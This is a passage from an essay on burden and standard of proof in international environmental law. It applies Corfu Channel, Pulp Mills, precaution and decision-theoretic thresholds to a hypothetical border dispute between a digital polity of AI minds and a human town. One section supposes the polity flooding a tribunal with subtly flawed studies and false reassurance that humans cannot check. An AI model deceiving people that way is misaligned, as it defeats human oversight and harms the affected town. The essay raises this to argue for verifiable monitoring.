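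In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Jutta Brunnée thinks this clears up a confusion in the Court's earlier judgments, which seemed to require actual harm before a state could breach the duty of prevention. A town that wanted the polity to build heat-storage ponds would therefore have to prove a risk and a lack of care, while the bereaved families would also have to prove that the heat killed someone.

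The Court has no single standard of proof. In *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* (2010), one of the Pulp Mills judges points out that the Court had demanded a high level of certainty for charges as grave as genocide, which implies a lower level for less serious ones. He would have asked Argentina to prove its environmental claims only on the balance of probabilities, because a higher standard would make such claims almost impossible to prove. He still thought Argentina had failed to meet even that standard. His rule is more workable than the "clear and convincing evidence" required in 1941.

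### When the evidence is across the border

The main case on evidence that lies in another state's territory is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Britain couldn't show who had laid the mines that hit its destroyers. It first argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's help. Its witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, had seen mines being loaded onto the ships in a Yugoslav port but had not seen anyone lay them. The Court held that such a serious charge required more certainty.

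Britain also argued that nobody could have mined the channel without Albania noticing. The Court said that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself justify presuming this or shift the burden of proof. But because a victim often can't get direct evidence from territory another state controls, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

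The Court concluded from several facts that Albania must have known about the minelaying. Albania had watched the channel so closely that it fired on passing ships. When the British navy later swept the mines, Albania protested about the sweeping but not about the mines, and it never opened an inquiry. Naval experts sent by the Court estimated that laying the mines, the nearest of them only 500 metres from the shore, had taken at least two hours. The experts also had a blacked-out motor vessel sail past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night, and observers there clearly saw and heard it.

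*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, says that letting Britain rely on such evidence in practice shifted the burden of proof. This seems slightly exaggerated, because Albania might well have won if the vessel had passed unseen.

The town could use the same kind of reasoning. It can't see into the polity's control rooms, but satellites can photograph hot roofs, and the grid operator knows how much power it sold. The polity's knowledge would be especially easy to infer, since it forecasts the wind to run its own cooling system and can hardly deny knowing where the warm air went. The town wouldn't need to show what any digital mind intended. Marques, who studies law and cybersecurity, argues that AI systems are often too opaque for anyone to reconstruct an intention, and so expects international law to rely increasingly on effects, causation and whether a state could reasonably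 have foreseen the harm.

The 1949 judgment also limits how a state may gather evidence. Britain had swept the mines against Albania's wishes, partly to secure them as evidence before anyone could remove them. The Court rejected this excuse because, in practice, only the most powerful states could use a right to collect evidence this way. In the border example, the digital polity might be the more powerful side, and it would not be allowed to break into the town hospital's records to check the number of deaths.

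The Court was also lenient about withheld documents. It asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether the ships were spying on Albania's coastal defences. Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. A polity that kept its power records secret could cite that ruling.

### Precaution and the Pulp Mills ruling

In Pulp Mills, Argentina argued that its river treaty with Uruguay took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay bore the burden of proving that the mill would not cause significant damage. Failing that, it said, both countries should bear that burden equally. The Court replied that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof, and that nothing in the treaty divided the burden equally.

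Argentina's argument had some scholarly support. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, notes that one interpretation of the principle between states is that it shifts the burden of proof. The disagreement arises partly because people use the same name for quite different rules. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, ranks these rules by strength. The weak version, in the Rio Declaration, does not mention the burden of proof. A stronger version, which a conference of scientists, lawyers and activists adopted at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, places the burden on whoever proposes the activity. The strongest forbids the activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this requires complete certainty, which is a higher standard of proof than criminal courts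 apply.

The Court expected Uruguay to cooperate by providing any evidence it had, though it didn't specify a penalty for withholding it. Such cooperation could help the town more than a small change in the standard of proof, because the polity's hourly power readings would show almost exactly how much heat the polity had released.

Both governments had let some of their scientific experts address the Court as counsel, so the other side couldn't question them as witnesses. The Court said it would have found proper expert testimony more useful, and Greenwood called the practice unhelpful and unfair. Two dissenting judges, Al-Khasawneh and Simma, thought the Court should have appointed its own experts, as it had in 1949. Court-appointed experts would matter even more if one party's experts could write ten thousand pages overnight.

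### Laws that do reverse the burden

Legislatures and treaty-makers have reversed the burden of proof for some activities. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show that a new medicine is both safe and effective before they sell it. European chemicals law has applied the rule "no data, no market" since 2007. The 1996 London Protocol bans dumping waste at sea except for a short list of materials, and even those need a permit.

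Licensing systems work partly because an authority can refuse the licence. No such authority stands above two neighbouring states, so the polity and the town's country would have to create one by treaty and agree on what counts as sufficient proof.

The law can also reverse the burden on a single point, such as causation. *The European Court of Justice hands down a series of decisions* (Parance, 2010) describes rulings that made environmental damage easier to trace to a polluter, to serve the polluter-pays principle. In the leading case, about pollution near a Sicilian port, the court let authorities presume that a plant was responsible if they had plausible evidence, such as the plant's closeness to the pollution and its use of the same substances. The operator could then rebut the presumption.

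A chemist may be able to match a pollutant in the soil to one in a factory's tanks, but heat can't be matched to its source this way, because warm air from the polity is indistinguishable from warm air from a bus.

The International Court of Justice had found that Uganda failed in its duties while occupying the Congolese district of Ituri. When the Court set the compensation Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2022, it required Uganda to show that particular injuries in Ituri were not due to that failure. By analogy, a digital polity that had already broken its duty of care might have to show that later damage in a human town was not due to that breach, but the analogy is loose because the polity does not occupy the town.

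### How likely harm should be

When a treaty or regulator decides whether to restrain an activity before anyone knows if it is harmful, it needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Suppose the probability that the activity is harmful is *p*. Let *C*₁ be the cost of restraining it when it was harmless, and *C*₂ the cost of permitting it when it was harmful. Restraint is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. The expected cost of permission is *pC*₂. Restraint is the better choice when

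*pC*₂ > (1 − *p*)*C*₁, which means *p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If *C*₂ is nine times *C*₁, the threshold is 10 per cent. A regulator should then stop an activity with an 11 per cent chance of being harmful, even though it is probably harmless.

*C*₂ is smaller than the harm itself, because restraint causes some loss even when it is justified. If a restraint causes a loss of 1 and would prevent harm of 10, permitting the harmful activity leaves everyone only 9 worse off. The threshold is therefore the loss from the restraint divided by the harm it would prevent.

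Kaivanto reaches the same rule for AI regulation when the evidence can't distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones. When the evidence can distinguish them to some degree, Kaivanto recommends immediate prohibition or permission only if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Otherwise, regulators should wait and monitor. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) make a related criticism of scientists' usual 5 per cent convention for statistical tests, which stays the same however serious each kind of mistake would be. A finding of "no statistically significant warming" in the town would not show that the heat was safe to ignore.

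A test result also doesn't directly give the probability in the formula. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm on 90 per cent of the nights when the polity has overheated the town and on 9 per cent of other nights. An alarm is ten times as likely on a harmful night. If half of all nights are harmful, an alarm means a 91 per cent chance of harm. If only one night in a hundred is harmful, the chance is about 9 per cent, just under the one-in-ten threshold. How strongly evidence points to a conclusion is therefore different from how probable the conclusion is, a distinction Kaplow (2024) considers central to understanding legal decision rules.

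A 10 per cent threshold is compatible with a court deciding what is more likely than not, because the two apply to different facts. The town could convince a court that a dam has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and because the duty of prevention covers risks, it would not have to prove that the dam would probably fail. To get compensation after a flood, it would have to prove that the dam caused the damage.

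The harder objection is that such a threshold restrains many parties who were doing no harm. If a regulator restrains ten activities that each have a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, about nine of the restraints will be unnecessary. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) discusses a similar proposal in criminal law, which would use a utilitarian calculation to decide how probable a future crime must be before a court imposes a preventive sanction. Many people would find it unjust to detain someone who would probably never have committed the crime. Slowing a data centre for one night is much less troubling, unless digital people live in it.

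### Counting digital welfare

The 10 per cent figure may leave out the digital minds' losses. Suppose the restraint limits how many machines the polity can run. Human customers lose services worth 1, and the limit would prevent harm of 10 to the town. If the digital minds lose another 4, *C*₁ rises from 1 to 5. *C*₂ should also fall from 9 to 5, because the minds bear that loss even when the restraint is justified. The correct threshold is therefore 50 per cent. Leaving *C*₂ at 9 would give 5/14, or about 36 per cent.

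If the digital minds' loss rises to 9, the threshold reaches 100 per cent, and no amount of evidence would justify the restraint. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries could easily lose that much. A human government might respond by leaving digital welfare out of the calculation, but that would treat the polity's inhabitants as if they didn't matter.

The rule adds up gains and losses on both sides of the border, which the no-harm principle does not do. Under that principle, a state must take care to prevent significant harm to its neighbours even if its own people would gain more from causing it. The rule is therefore a better guide to choosing between precautions than to deciding whether the polity owes the town any protection. Extreme values also make the rule useless. The threshold falls to zero if people regard a harm as infinitely bad, and rises to 100 per cent if they regard a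 freedom as infinitely valuable. Kaivanto calls these "protected values" and excludes them from the model because nobody can trade them off against anything else.

### Thresholds for the four spillovers

Some mistaken restraints do more harm than others, so each spillover can have several thresholds. The harm figures in this table are invented, in arbitrary units, and include losses to digital minds.

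| Spillover | Restraint | *C*₁ | *C*₂ | Restrain if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Store heat on still nights | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Water | Cool with air during a drought | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Economic pressure | Ban digital accountants for five years | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Culture | Make paid persuaders disclose their aims | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Culture | Ban digital novels | 8 | 2 | 80% |

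Heat easily meets the 5 per cent threshold. Researchers still disagree about what the temperature readings around today's data centres show, and the earlier estimate of 4°C on a clear night is probably too high for the polity. But even a one-in-ten chance that the estimate is roughly right would be reason enough to store the heat.

Water use is easier to measure, since a gauge on the polity's intake pipe records it, but it is uncertain whether the loss will kill fish or crops downstream. The restraint, air cooling, also sends more heat to the town. That effect belongs in *C*₁, and on a still night it could push the threshold well above 30 per cent.

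With *economic pressure*, the two sides may hardly dispute the facts. The town's accountants could show from their invoices that they had lost their clients to the polity. The two sides would disagree about whether the loss counts as a harm, given that the customers gain what the accountants lose, and better evidence won't settle that. If it doesn't count, the ban prevents no harm, and the loss can't justify it, however probable. Under present law, the burden of proof would seldom arise, since the no-harm principle does not cover the loss.

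Cultural influence is the most uncertain of the four, because experiments have measured persuasion over weeks or months, while the town worries about decades. A small chance of harm is enough to justify requiring paid persuaders to disclose their aims, because the burden is so light. The town would have to be fairly sure that its residents' new tastes were harmful before it could justify banning novels, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that.

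Both governments would also have to believe the evidence. Kaivanto points out that people who don't trust the science behave as if it contained no information, so they decide by their own view of the costs. If humans and digital minds each distrusted all of the other's studies, they could look at the same data and still disagree, each consistently with their own values.

### Whether the polity should have the burden

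The case for making the polity prove its safety usually starts from its better access to evidence. It owns the meters and can probably model the air over the town better than the town can. The town would find it expensive, and perhaps impossible, to reconstruct this evidence from outside. This is a good reason to make the polity produce its records and forecasts, but not to rule against it if the evidence is still unclear after it has handed over everything.

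A stronger argument for placing the burden of proof on the polity is that it could produce evidence humans can't check. If the town has the burden, the polity wins whenever it creates enough doubt, and a very capable society could do that easily. It could publish a thousand studies blaming the air conditioners, each with a subtle flaw that would take a human scientist a month to find. If the polity had the burden, it would gain nothing by creating doubt.

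It would also reward false reassurance, because the polity would win by convincing a tribunal that the heat was harmless. So humans should be able to test the evidence, whoever has the burden of proof. A sealed meter that both sides have calibrated is better than a brilliant simulation. Computer-checked proofs can help a little by showing that a forecast follows from its assumptions, but they can't show that the assumptions are true of the town.

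A treaty could require the polity to show, on the balance of probabilities, that it would not warm the town by more than 1°C in any of a dozen listed kinds of weather. The polity could object that nobody can prove a negative, but it would not have to show that a machine will never hurt anyone, which is impossible. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines based on specific evidence of acceptable risk.

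A reversed burden could also become a hidden veto if the town's government judged the proof, because it could keep asking for more studies. Argentina sought something close to a veto in Pulp Mills when it argued that Uruguay could not build until the Court had ruled. The Court held instead that once the negotiation period had ended, Uruguay could build at its own risk. Greenwood explains that if the mill had broken the treaty's pollution rules, the Court might have ordered Uruguay to restore the river or pay damages. A neutral panel with a fixed deadline would avoid the veto.

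The humans should worry most about the same rule being applied to them. Suppose an old substation in the town might send a surge across the border. The town's engineers hold the maintenance records, so by the argument from access they would have to prove it safe. Replacing the substation costs 1. If the surge would do 10 worth of damage to equipment, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it would also kill a thousand digital minds, raising the harm to 10,000, the threshold is 0.01 per cent. The town's engineers could probably not show that an old substation was that safe, and the polity's engineers could point out every unjustified assumption in their case.

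A rule that placed the burden of proof only on digital societies would spare humans that burden, but would be hard to defend to anyone who thinks the two populations have equal claims. A fairer rule would require whichever side controls the evidence to produce it. The claimant would still bear the burden of persuasion, unless the other side destroyed or withheld its records.

### Monitoring, inspection, bonds and presumptions

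*Joint monitoring* leaves fewer facts to prove. After the Pulp Mills judgment, Greenwood stressed that Uruguay still had to monitor the mill's discharges and that both countries had to cooperate through their river commission. Later in 2010, the two countries agreed that scientists from both sides would monitor the mill and the river. In the border example, the two governments could place recorders upwind of the polity, at the border and in the town, and agree in advance to accept the readings.

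*Rights of inspection*, like those the Trail Smelter investigators had, would let the town check the parts of the system that recorders don't monitor. Inspectors of a digital polity would need access to its power meters and cooling plant, but usually not to its computers' memory, where they might read somebody's thoughts. The polity would want matching rights. To test the claim that its heat had killed people, it might ask to see death certificates and indoor temperature records, and the families could reasonably ask for privacy too.

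A tribunal draws an *adverse inference* when it assumes that evidence a party withheld without a good excuse would have hurt that party's case. This gives the side with the records a reason to keep them. The Court declined to draw this inference against Britain in 1949, so a treaty should state it explicitly. For example, whenever the polity's meter readings were missing, the tribunal could assume that the polity had been running at its full 10 gigawatts. The inference would be less appropriate for secrets with no substitute, such as a mind's private memories.

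A *bond* uses the polity's superior knowledge without requiring the town to verify it. Suppose the polity could save $5 million a year by not storing its heat. The treaty lets it skip storage if it first deposits $40 million, which it loses if the town suffers significant harm. At 5 per cent interest, the deposit costs it $2 million a year. If it believes the chance of harm in a year is *p*, it also expects to lose $40 million × *p*, so skipping storage pays only if *p* is below 7.5 per cent. A polity that knew the true risk was 20 per cent would store its heat, even if no human could follow its model.

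The deposit works only if it covers the possible damage and the polity cares about money. The two sides must still decide afterwards whether the harm occurred and who caused it. Some people would also object to letting the polity stake money against their grandparents' lives.

*Presumptions* can decide who wins while the evidence is poor, then lapse as it improves. Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990 presumes that a plant caused the damage if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances, unless the operator shows that it ran the plant properly. This encourages operators to keep good records. The polity and the town could adopt a similar rule for the first few years, presuming that the polity caused any unusual warmth on still nights until joint measurements show otherwise.

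The polity could end that presumption with an experiment. It would run at full power on some still nights and store most of its heat on others, chosen at random. The recorders would measure the town's temperature on both sets of nights, and the difference between the two averages would estimate the polity's effect, since buses and air conditioners would, on average, warm both sets equally. If the temperature otherwise varied by about 1.5°C from night to night, twenty nights of each kind would be enough to measure the effect to within about 1°C.

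Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, limited trials under close supervision, for activities in the wait-and-monitor range. The polity could start with 1 gigawatt, which by the earlier estimate would warm the town by 0.4°C on a clear night. But measuring the effect to within 0.4°C would take about 110 nights of each kind, so a trial small enough to be safe could take years to produce an answer. Kaivanto also doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose AI, because it has so many possible uses that nobody can credibly estimate how much harm a mistake would do. The same doubt would apply to a trial of the polity's whole economy or culture, but much less to one of its cooling system.

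Any such evidence would also go out of date. Measurements taken at 10 gigawatts are a poor guide to the effect of 20, particularly if the new machines are closer to the town. A polity that doubled its power use every year would reach 20 before the town had finished analysing the first year's data. The treaty could therefore revive the presumption each time the polity's power use rose by, say, a quarter. This would give a polity that wanted to grow quickly a reason to help its neighbours finish their measurements sooner.
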